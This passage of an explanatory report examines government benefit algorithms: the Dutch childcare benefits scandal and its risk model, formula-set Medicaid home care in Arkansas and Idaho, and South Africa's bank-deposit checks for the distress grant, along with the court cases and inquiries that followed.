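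How much the judges knew is still in dispute. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the judicial division, testified that Toeslagen had always told the court it would arrange a repayment plan, as NL Times reported in *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). He said it later emerged that Toeslagen had not followed the guidelines on what people could afford. The House of Representatives' report on a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), concludes that the administrative courts were aware of the devastating results and ignored them. The 2013 ruling gives that conclusion some support, because it records the woman's plea. Even with a repayment plan, she would have owed the same amount.

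On 23 October 2019 the court reversed itself, although the relevant wording of the law had not changed. The judges now read the Childcare Act, which makes the benefit depend on a parent's costs, as allowing a partial benefit for the costs the parent had paid. That reading left Toeslagen a choice, so the proportionality test applied after all. The judges accepted that the strict rule might deter false claims, but they did not accept that this justified taking away the whole benefit from a parent who had demonstrably paid part of the costs.

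### What the risk model did

Many accounts blame the scandal on an algorithm. From 2013, Toeslagen used one called the *risk classification model*, which was separate from SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system that a court halted in 2020. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined the model's records and questioned the people who ran it.

Toeslagen's software calculated a draft decision for each new application or change. Once a month, before the drafts became final, the model gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and gave higher scores to applications that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. The score was the sum of points on a scorecard of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. An employee said that staff manually checked the 100 riskiest applications. Toeslagen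 said that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that.

A high score put the draft decision on hold. An official might then check the details, telephone the parent or ask for documents, which could delay payment of the new amount. If the official approved the application, Toeslagen paid the benefit with any arrears. The official could not see which indicators had raised the score, and so could not tell a parent why it was high.

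Amnesty International describes a more severe effect than the regulator's report it cites. Amnesty writes that families selected by the model had their benefits suspended immediately, but the report describes only delayed payment and requests for evidence. A delay could still hurt a family with a nursery bill to pay.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of Toeslagen said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Foreign parents who live in the country lawfully are entitled to the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used nationality as a rough proxy for the risk of error. The regulator judged this unnecessary and discriminatory. Scorecards and training records show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the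 tax authority says it had been there since 2013. Toeslagen removed the indicator because it had stopped predicting errors. In 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected that answer in 2019.

The model's stated purpose was to catch errors before Toeslagen paid out, so that parents would not face large repayments later. It did not calculate anyone's debt, and it cannot explain the harsh reclaims that came before it. Toeslagen had settled on the all-or-nothing rule years earlier, and in 2019 parents it had accused of intent or gross negligence still owed €192 million from the years 2005 to 2012.

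The model sent foreign parents to manual checks more often than their circumstances justified. Those checks were dangerous because, under the all-or-nothing rule, an official who found a missing signature could cancel a year's benefit. If the "incorrect" examples used to train the model included applications that staff had rejected over minor errors, it would also have learned to flag similar applications.

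### Group investigations and the blacklist

Toeslagen did some of the worst damage by investigating whole groups of parents. It was already doing this before 2013, when news broke that a criminal gang had collected Dutch rent and health benefits by registering Bulgarians at false addresses. Weekers told Toeslagen's staff in person that he wanted a tougher approach. The finance ministry gave Toeslagen an extra €25 million a year for checks, on condition that it cut undue benefit payments by the same amount. A new team, called CAF, was to pursue "facilitators", the people who organised large-scale fraud.

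When CAF suspected a nursery or childminding agency, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it, sometimes in the middle of the year and before it had examined any of them individually. It then demanded evidence from each family, and in the best-known case, CAF 11, a single missing document was enough to make parents repay several years of benefit. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80 percent of the parents were at fault. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures to support this assumption. In CAF 11, the investigators concluded that the childcare agency had not committed fraud, but Toeslagen still pursued the parents.

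Officials also searched by nationality in these investigations, using database queries separate from the risk model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, according to Amnesty International.

The tax authority kept a separate register of people it suspected of fraud, a blacklist called FSV. In 2021, the accountancy firm PwC investigated how it affected individuals. A blacklist does a different kind of harm from a reclaim, because the suspicion can spread from one office to another. The second parliamentary inquiry found that government bodies had made the consequences for people worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

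### The label that barred payment plans

Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. Toeslagen would set monthly instalments according to what they could afford and, after two years, stop actively pursuing the rest. It refused the plan to parents if it thought their debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which for Esther would be €750 each. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Debt counsellors could also turn them away because of the "intent or gross negligence" label.

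Between 2012 and 2019, Toeslagen applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample and found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by current standards, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had not explained it to the parent, or had no clear case of intent or gross negligence. Officials often applied the label because a parent had reported late that childcare had ended. In many cases, no second official had reviewed the decision.

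A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label, without any check, to every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. The aim was to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The parliamentary committee could not establish what became of the proposal, though Amnesty International describes the threshold as standard practice. Other official notes confirm that Toeslagen used some minimum amount when it applied the label, and that this often affected the most vulnerable people, who had the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

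Under this threshold, a large debt counted as a sign of bad faith, but the all-or-nothing rule had already inflated the debts. In Esther's case, a proportionate reclaim would be €450, far below the €3,000 threshold, and she could ask for an affordable repayment plan. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same missing receipt leaves her owing €18,000, which puts her over the threshold and classes her as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

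### What the decisions left out

Toeslagen often had the evidence it needed to make proportionate decisions. A parent's file could contain proof that she had paid nearly all her bills, but under the all-or-nothing rule that proof did not affect the decision.

Parents' good faith mattered just as little. Some childcare providers advertised "free childcare" and led parents to believe they did not have to pay a contribution. In August 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that reclaiming the full benefit seemed a very heavy punishment for parents who did not know the contribution was required. Later that year, a committee of ministers wrote to parliament that deliberate fraud differed from honest mistakes and that the government should start from trust. By then Toeslagen's campaign was well under way, and the letter hardly affected it.

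A family's means could affect only the payment plan, and the label ruled that plan out. In the statement *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), the tax authority's former director-general acknowledges that repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros, pushed families into poverty and strained relationships. Amnesty International also reports evictions, job losses, mental illness and divorce.

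No step of the process required anyone to ask what a repayment would do to the children. Toeslagen could deduct an old debt from a family's current childcare benefit. In early 2018 the National Ombudsman asked Toeslagen whether it could reduce or stop these deductions at a parent's request, because parents could no longer pay for childcare. Toeslagen agreed to tell parents that this was possible. NL Times (2024), in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, reports that hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result of the scandal. This press figure does not separate the effect of the debts from that of a family's other difficulties.

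The number of families affected is also uncertain. According to Amnesty, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. Some of them may not have qualified, and other parents had yet to apply.

### How it came out

In March 2017, the Council of State ruled in favour of parents who had challenged Toeslagen. It held that Toeslagen had broken the rules when it stopped the family's benefit partway through the year, and that it could not then use bills left unpaid after the stop as grounds for cancelling the benefit for the earlier months. The judges presented this as an exception for careless conduct by Toeslagen, and left the all-or-nothing rule in place. The same month, a senior legal specialist inside Toeslagen sent its managers a memo saying that it had made mistakes and should compensate the parents. Nobody passed the memo on to the state secretary, Eric Wiebes.

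In August 2017 the Ombudsman reported in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play") that Toeslagen had treated the 232 families in the CAF 11 case with disproportionate harshness and left them in severe financial trouble. A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He has since called that answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted that the case had gone wrong but thought it was isolated.

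Some of the evidence about nationality came from childcare providers. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after Toeslagen stopped the benefits of half its parents, almost all of whom were of foreign origin. The tax publication Nextens reports that these complaints led to the regulator's investigation, and that journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw worked together to examine how the tax authority had used the data.

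Members of parliament asked about the intent label in May 2018 and got only general answers. At the end of August 2019 the Socialist Party presented a dossier of complaints, which newspapers and broadcasters covered, and in October the finance committee demanded details. Officials did not explain to Snel how Toeslagen had been using the label until then. Snel testified to the parliamentary committee that he had begun to doubt in March 2019 that CAF 11 was an isolated case. That summer he learned that Toeslagen was still seizing assets from parents in similar cases, and he agreed not to pause the seizures. He paused them in November, under pressure from parliament.

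On 9 October 2019, two weeks before the court reversed its position, Snel and the state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, decided to work out a proportionate method to replace the rule. On 14 November Donner's committee concluded that Toeslagen had shown "institutional bias" in CAF 11. Proportionate awards began on 25 December.

### The inquiries and compensation

Parliament limited the 2020 inquiry to what ministers and top officials had known, leaving the blacklists and risk profiles outside its remit. The committee still blamed all three branches of government. It found that the legislature had passed a very strict law without a hardship clause, Toeslagen had applied it as a mass process, and the courts had for years failed to protect individuals. The cabinet replied on 15 January 2021, the day it resigned. Its reply, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport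 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), came with a decree for quick lump-sum payments to parents. The data protection regulator also fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data, according to the trade magazine Computable.

The second inquiry examined how the scandal could have happened and looked at social security as a whole. The House of Representatives report traces much of the harm to laws that made citizens responsible for complicated information and treated their mistakes as fraud. It also criticises the budget cuts, the "business cases" that required agencies to earn back the cost of fraud checks, and the members of parliament and journalists who had pressed for a tougher approach. It recommends giving citizens a right to personal contact with the government, abolishing the benefits system and moving the Council of State's judicial division to the ordinary judiciary.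 The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place.

In December 2020 the government promised a flat €30,000 in compensation to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. By June 2021 it had paid about 19,000 parents. A flat payment spares parents another long demand for evidence, but assessing each family's actual losses takes far longer. Amnesty International reported in October 2021 that the procedure had become almost unworkable, that some parents would wait years for a settlement, and that the scheme offered no separate redress for discrimination.

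## Medicaid home care in Arkansas and Idaho: hours and budgets set by formula

In Arkansas and Idaho, formulas decided how much help disabled people would get over the coming year, whereas Robodebt and the Dutch reclaims took back money that people had often already spent. A low allocation could leave a disabled person in bed without a meal.

Both states ran these programmes under Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states. A state can use a "waiver" of the usual federal rules to pay for help at home for people who qualify for care in an institution. Home care usually costs less. *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help, cites official estimates of $8,504 a year per person for services under the state's waiver and $47,580 for nursing home services.

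### Twenty-three groups

Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of paid help the person should have. A computerised questionnaire with 286 questions then replaced the original 30, but the nurse still decided the hours. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The algorithm came from interRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers. Its president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, began developing such tools for nursing homes in the 1980s.

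The nurse still asked all 286 questions. Many of the answers were scores for everyday tasks such as eating or turning over in bed, from 0 for "independent" to 6 for "total dependence". *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, reported that only about 60 items affected the hours. They included diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, treatments such as dialysis, and recent symptoms such as fever or weight loss. The software used a flowchart to sort people into 23 groups based on these answers. The department had set a fixed number of weekly hours for each group, between 6 and 81. The nurse could not move anyone to another group, a restriction that Australia later placed on its home-care assessors.

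Few people got near the top of that range. Nobody had qualified for 81 hours a week by September 2016, and in November 158 people were in the group that received 46. Most recipients could get no more than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. Under the old programmes, nurses could award up to 48 hours to older people and 56 to younger disabled adults.

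Bradley Ledgerwood, of Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity. His mother gave up her job to care for him, and the state paid her a small hourly rate for the hours it approved. He had the maximum of 56 hours a week until February 2016, when the new system cut them to 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy but lives alone, went from 56 hours to 32 as well, although her condition had not improved. When she protested, the assessor told her that this was what the computer showed.

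A flowchart also produces sudden jumps in hours. Suppose, as an invented example, that it puts people who score 4 for eating ("extensive assistance") in a group that gets 32 hours a week, and people who score 3 ("limited assistance") in a group that gets 22. A nurse's choice between the two scores would then change a person's care by ten hours a week, or about 43 a month, until the next yearly assessment. Lawyers for Arkansas recipients found real jumps of this size, in which a one-point difference on any of a handful of items reduced some people's care by dozens of hours a month. Fries told Lecher that such systems always have problem cases at the margin.

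### Who lost hours

Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued the department in January 2017. The state's chief justice, Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood*, set out the weekly hours they reported:

| Recipient | Main conditions | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
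| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, chronic lung disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | Partial paralysis of all four limbs | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Leg amputation, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones testified that after the cut she had to stay in soiled clothing, which irritated her skin, and that she went without food because she could not prepare meals. She could not afford more care and had no family or friends nearby. The other six gave sworn statements describing similar problems, including missed treatments and a greater risk of falling.

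The department reviewed the programme in May 2016 and found that hours had fallen for 47 percent of recipients, or roughly 4,000 people, and risen for 43 percent. It gave no figures for the size of the changes and did not break the results down by disability.

About 100 people came to Legal Aid over roughly a year. Most had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. These clients may not represent the whole programme, since people who lost hours were more likely to seek a lawyer. But Legal Aid's conclusion that the most disabled people were hit hardest is consistent with the hours assigned to each group. So few groups were assigned more than 40 hours that almost anyone who had been getting 56 was bound to lose some.

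### Answers that were literally true

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented Ledgerwood, kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". One of the assessment's variables was foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) describes another case, in which an assessor marked a double amputee as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair.

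Each answer makes some sense if the assessor takes the question literally. Under the old system, such an answer might have done no harm, because a nurse who wrote "no foot problems" had still seen the missing foot and could allow for it when she set the hours. After 2016, software set the hours using only the recorded answers.

Some questions were narrower than they sounded. Legal Aid warned recipients that "eating" meant getting food and drink into the mouth, not preparing a meal. Jones's trouble preparing meals would not have counted there, though another question may have covered it, since Legal Aid did not list every item that counted.

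De Liban also says that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving them to a different branch of the flowchart. Fries denies this and says the algorithm accounts for it.

Even perfect answers would not have shown how much help a person needed, because Fries told The Guardian that the system is not designed to calculate that. It divides whatever care the state is willing to fund, so that one group might get two or three times as much as another, and the state decides how many hours each group gets. Arkansas could not show how it had set the hours, and the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used.

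### Mistakes that surfaced in court

Before the 2017 case, Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs had sued the department in federal court. Fries testified there in 2016 and, at De Liban's request, went through Jacobs's assessment to work out which group she belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the department agreed to restore Jacobs's hours.

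A private company, the Center for Information Management, had supplied the software. The company had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The Markup (2020) describes both as unintended failures by the vendor, but the company's president, Douglas Zimmer, accepted blame only for the cerebral palsy error. New York also used the version without diabetes, and Fries called the choice between versions very marginal. Yet his own report to Arkansas estimated that leaving out diabetes had adversely affected about 19 percent of recipients.

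Nobody at the department understood the algorithm well enough to catch these faults. Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge of ARChoices, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of no one in the department who could.

Recipients could appeal, but only 9 of 281 appeals over two years succeeded, according to a count cited in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette coverage of a September 2018 legislative hearing. Thomas Nichols of Disability Rights Arkansas, an advocacy group, told legislators that recipients could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. In some appeal hearings, he said, the recipient lost even after doctors and nurses testified that the person would probably die without more hours.

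When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that recipients who had not appealed had given up the right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how a recipient could have found a software fault that the department had missed. After some discussion, one official wrote that compensating these people "feels like the right thing to do".

### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Idaho's programme served about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities and gave each a yearly budget. An assessor visited the person, usually with a relative or guardian present, and filled in a six-page inventory of needs and a commercial questionnaire about the person's skills and behaviour, the Scales of Independent Behavior. A spreadsheet then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer.

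The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for a woman identified as K.C. Her budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

24,476.75 − 3,190.68 + 8,881.87 = $30,167.94.

Other answers then moved the total up or down. A state employee had calculated the amounts by using statistical software to predict people's spending from their assessments and past spending. Past spending is a poor proxy for need for anyone who had been going without help.

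Around 2011 the state re-ran its statistics, and many budgets dropped. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee about some of the people he represented. The budget of Matthew S., a 40-year-old man, fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were cut. Christie Mathwig, who lived where wildfires and winter storms were common and could not evacuate by herself, faced a 21 percent cut that would have ended her 24-hour help.

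Eppink wrote to ask how the state had calculated these budgets, and its lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret". He sued in 2012 in the case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the method. It was a fairly basic Excel file with the formulas in hidden cells. The case might have failed without that order. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) found that people who challenge an algorithm without access to evidence seldom win. Even with the formulas, Eppink could not find an official who could explain why particular people had lost so much. Each witness referred him to a colleague, and the referrals eventually went in a circle.

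### The records behind the formula

The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In hundreds of others the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems, and some were incomplete or absurd, such as one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, or 21 percent of the original set. Nobody looked into why the other 265 had failed at the time, but a later analysis found that they were missing essential assessment answers.

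Idaho argued that 733 records were still enough for statistically significant results. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The state's argument is also statistically doubtful because, while losing records at random only makes the formula's weights less precise, losing them systematically can make the formula wrong about the people who are missing, however many records remain. At least some of the loss was systematic, since a change of database had left one region of the state substantially underrepresented.

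A programme manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants had calculated budgets that might need raising, and the state's analyst estimated that up to 10 percent had inadequate budgets. The state replied that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. This did not reassure Winmill, because hundreds of people can have too little even when average spending is below budget.

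The state had once let staff reconsider calculated budgets, and they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. If the reviews went mainly to people who thought their budgets were too low, that figure overstates the programme's overall error rate. The state later abolished these reviews. It also knew that the formula needed recalculating every year but had not recalculated it. The programme manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing the tool during the case.

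### The due-process ruling

The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without a fair procedure, and an appeals court had already held that the participants' benefits were property. Courts decide how much procedure is fair by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a wrong decision, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost and other consequences for the government.

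In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating the Constitution. An effective appeals process might have corrected the errors, but Idaho's could not. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the state had never defined that phrase, nor had it told people why it turned them down. Participants could not bring the scored questionnaire booklet to a hearing because its publisher wanted it kept confidential, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

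Many participants could not have managed an appeal alone. In March 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. The programme manager said "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the state made sure that someone filed an appeal for a person with no family, guardian or willing volunteer.

Winmill gave Idaho 90 days to plan how it would improve the tool and test it regularly, define the standard for raising a budget, allow the booklet as evidence, and find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut. He wrote that he was not requiring perfection. He also refused to rule that any cut made for budgetary reasons would unlawfully put participants at risk of institutional care, because such a ruling would have required Idaho to ignore its budget.

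### The case for a formula

Arkansas officials said the old system allowed favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the new one was more objective. Their concern is plausible, since US disability judges differ so much in their decisions. But recipients pointed out that the state had produced no evidence of such bias among its nurses.

The algorithm gave the same hours to any two people with identical answers, but two nurses could record different answers for the same person. De Liban says his team found wildly different scores for people whose condition had not changed between assessments, while Fries says studies suggest this is rare. A one-point difference between nurses can change a person's care by dozens of hours a month.

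Money was also short. Fries argues that a formula can at least divide any budget fairly, and that the state is to blame if it provides too little care. Officials said that creating ARChoices had allowed them to clear a waiting list of 554 people. One legislator asked whether the algorithm was "unfairly punishing" existing recipients so that the programme could serve more. Answering that would have required figures on the size of the cuts and increases, which the department had not provided. Cutting hours saves less if the people who lose them end up in nursing homes. De Liban knew of two people who had entered institutions because of the cuts.

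The state's strongest argument was that federal officials had left it no choice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says they approved the merged programme on the understanding that it would use "an objective tool" to set hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, wrote in a June 2018 email that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that Failla was answering a short and slanted letter from the state. He noted that before 2016 Arkansas had combined an electronic questionnaire with the nurses' judgement.

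Federal approval was not the reason the state made the cuts so abruptly. Fries says he recommends letting existing recipients keep their hours or adjusting them gradually, and giving staff some discretion to change the result. He says Arkansas ignored his advice, and he called what it did "really stupid".

### When a court stopped the algorithm

The Arkansas courts never ruled that the algorithm was inaccurate or unfair. In the 2016 case, the federal judge found fault with how the state had carried out the change, and the state responded with clearer notices and kept using the algorithm. The 2017 case was about how the department had adopted the rule. The department's public notice had not mentioned the algorithm, although the new method appeared in the 242-page packet. In December 2015, the department had also told recipients in writing that they would "continue to receive the same services".

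A county judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the state from reassessing the seven plaintiffs, and the state supreme court upheld his order in November 2017. On 14 May 2018 he barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it properly adopted the rule. Within days the department obtained an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019.

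The department said it now had no lawful way to set anyone's hours. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for their hours and 2,411 existing recipients were overdue for reassessment. Mark White, a deputy director in the department, said in "several instances" people had entered institutions while they waited. Legal Aid filed a second lawsuit in July to have nurses set the hours again. In September two legislative committees recommended against bringing the algorithm back, after hearing from recipients whose hours it had cut.

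Idaho's participants fared better while their case continued. The court had restored budgets to their level before July 2011 and stopped the state from cutting them until it could explain the cuts properly. A freeze protects people who already receive care, but it would not have helped the 1,869 new enrollees in Arkansas, who had no earlier hours to go back to. They needed someone to set their hours in the interim, and the department and Legal Aid could not agree on whether nurses could lawfully do so.

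### What came next

The department later adopted a new rule, and Griffen lifted his injunction. The department itself replaced the algorithm, under regulations written to take effect on 1 January 2019, although the Guardian describes the courts throwing it out in 2018. Assessors would now estimate how many minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The regulations also capped the yearly cost of each person's care at $30,000 for people who needed extensive or total help with moving, eating and using the bathroom, $20,000 for those who needed that much help with only two of the three, and $5,000 for those with lesser needs.

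Counting minutes comes closer to measuring need, but people who need more minutes may not get more care if spending is capped. In 2016 Arkansas was paying $18 an hour for a similar Medicaid service. At that rate, $30,000 a year buys about 32 hours a week, the same as Ledgerwood had received under the algorithm. People whose care already cost more than $30,000 could keep all of it in 2019 and 95 percent of it in 2020.

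The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette found that consultants hired by the state's nursing home association had helped draft these rules for months before the public saw them. The association had promised the governor in 2016 to find $250 million in Medicaid savings over five years. The department said its own staff had made all the policy decisions, including the caps.

The new system also made 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their help before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. The group says advocates had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

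In January 2026, Arkansas was still debating who should judge need. The department proposed having doctors, instead of a contractor, decide who qualifies for in-home personal care, which cost more than $212 million a year for about 17,000 people. Senator Missy Irvin objected that doctors depend on keeping their patients, and that a patient refused by one doctor could go to another. The department withdrew the plan to rework it, according to KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal*.

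Idaho settled its case in 2016 and began building a new tool, but it chose another commercial questionnaire whose publisher wanted to keep the assessors' manual from participants. The publisher eventually withdrew from Idaho rather than risk having to share the manual, which it sold on its website for $130. Eppink testified that early data on the new system suggested that, for one group of participants, the budgets would meet the needs of 23 percent only "somewhat" and those of another 23 percent "not at all". In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who assists the judge, to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

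Other states are adopting interRAI's tools. After Nebraska did so, nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities had their Medicaid funding for daily care cut, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Ohio and Indiana were introducing the system in September 2026.

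## South Africa's distress grant: bank deposits counted as income

In Arkansas, a nurse still visited each person before the software set their hours. Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant fill in an online form, and software then compares their details with government and bank records. In January 2025, a High Court judge declared these checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The government appealed, and the checks continue.

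### A grant for people with almost no income

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed adults who had no income and no other social grant. It is open to people aged 18 to 59 and has paid R370 (about US$23) a month since April 2024, up from R350 at first. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it for the Department of Social Development. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

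New regulations in April 2022 dropped the requirement to be unemployed and set an income limit of R350 a month. They also made the online form the only way to apply. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved 69 percent of applications in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied.

Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the new limit in court, and the government settled by raising it to R624 from August 2022. That matched the food poverty line at the time, an official estimate of what one person needs to buy enough food. The limit has not changed since, but the food poverty line had reached R855 by August 2026, according to allAfrica (2026). A person with R700 a month therefore doesn't qualify, despite having too little to buy enough food.

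### What the banks tell SASSA

SASSA checks every applicant each month. It first looks for their names in the records of the tax service, the Department of Home Affairs, the unemployment insurance fund and the student financial aid scheme. These records are often out of date and can list people long after they stopped receiving anything.

SASSA also asks the banks whether deposits into the applicant's account that month exceeded the limit. The banks answer only that question. When the limit was R595, a SASSA official said in GroundUp's *Unemployed mothers and caregivers struggle to access Covid-19 grant* that telling the agency where the money came from would violate the bank's relationship with its client. If the deposits exceed the limit, SASSA refuses that month's grant and gives the reason as "alternative income source identified", according to a list of refusal reasons in SAPeople's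 *SRD grant*. Under the April 2022 regulations, the banks' answer prevailed if it conflicted with the government databases.

Nomsa, an invented applicant, has no job and no income. In June her cousin sends R700 to her account for their grandmother, who has no bank account. Nomsa withdraws the money the same afternoon and gives it to her grandmother. Her bank reports more than R624 in deposits, so SASSA refuses her the R370 grant she should have received for June.

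If her cousin had sent R350 on 30 June and R350 on 1 July, Nomsa would have passed the check in both months. If she had forwarded the R700 to the account of an aunt who also claims the grant, both women would have failed and lost R740 between them, even though neither kept the R700. The applicants in the court case alleged this kind of double counting within households, among other faults.

Under this check, a few extra rand can also cost someone the whole grant. Someone who receives R620 in a month keeps the grant and has R990 to live on, while someone who receives R630 loses it and has only R630.

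The parties to the case disagree about which deposits should count. In its appeal papers, the National Treasury defined income and financial support as "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive", according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. The High Court defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. It defined financial support as other regular money that benefits the person and that they have a legal right to receive. The table applies both definitions to a R700 deposit.

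| Source of the R700 | Bank's answer | Counts under the Treasury's definition? | Counts under the High Court's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly wage | Above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly maintenance that a former husband must pay by law | Above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Loan from a neighbour | Above the limit | Yes | No |
| One-off gift from a relative | Above the limit | Yes | No |
| Money held for a grandmother | Above the limit | No | No |

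The Treasury's definition is defensible for gifts. The Treasury argues that the grant meets immediate needs month by month, so someone who receives a R1,000 gift in one month and nothing in the next should qualify only in the second. This rule accounts for when income arrives, unlike Robodebt, which spread real wages over the wrong fortnights. But Nomsa could not use her grandmother's money to survive, so the bank check gives the wrong result for her even by the Treasury's own standard.

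An appeal would not have helped her. The regulations let an applicant appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but barred any evidence that SASSA had not received with the application. The online form had a question about how much money she had received in the past month, including gifts, but she could not upload anything to explain it, so the tribunal could not have considered a letter from her cousin.

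### How many people the checks wrongly refuse

The best-known estimate of wrongful rejections comes from a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a team from the Treasury. SASSA was using unemployment data that were one to two years old, and South Africans move in and out of work often. From this the researchers inferred that the system was wrongly rejecting about 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They did not check individual files, and the estimate does not cover bank deposits like Nomsa's. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants cited a similar database error rate of 33 percent at the appeal in August 2026.

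Roberts also reports their figure that 99 percent of appeals to the tribunal fail. The tribunal process repeated the same checks and excluded new evidence, so it would have confirmed most of SASSA's mistaken refusals as well as the correct ones. The high failure rate is therefore little evidence that SASSA's refusals are nearly always right.

In August 2020, an early attempt to use the bank check led SASSA to decline about 1.9 million people who were already receiving the grant. The next month SASSA announced that it would reconsider the test, and noted in the same statement that the Auditor-General had found about 30,000 recipients who did not qualify. Some of the 1.9 million may well have had other income, but nobody could have established that from the size of their deposits.

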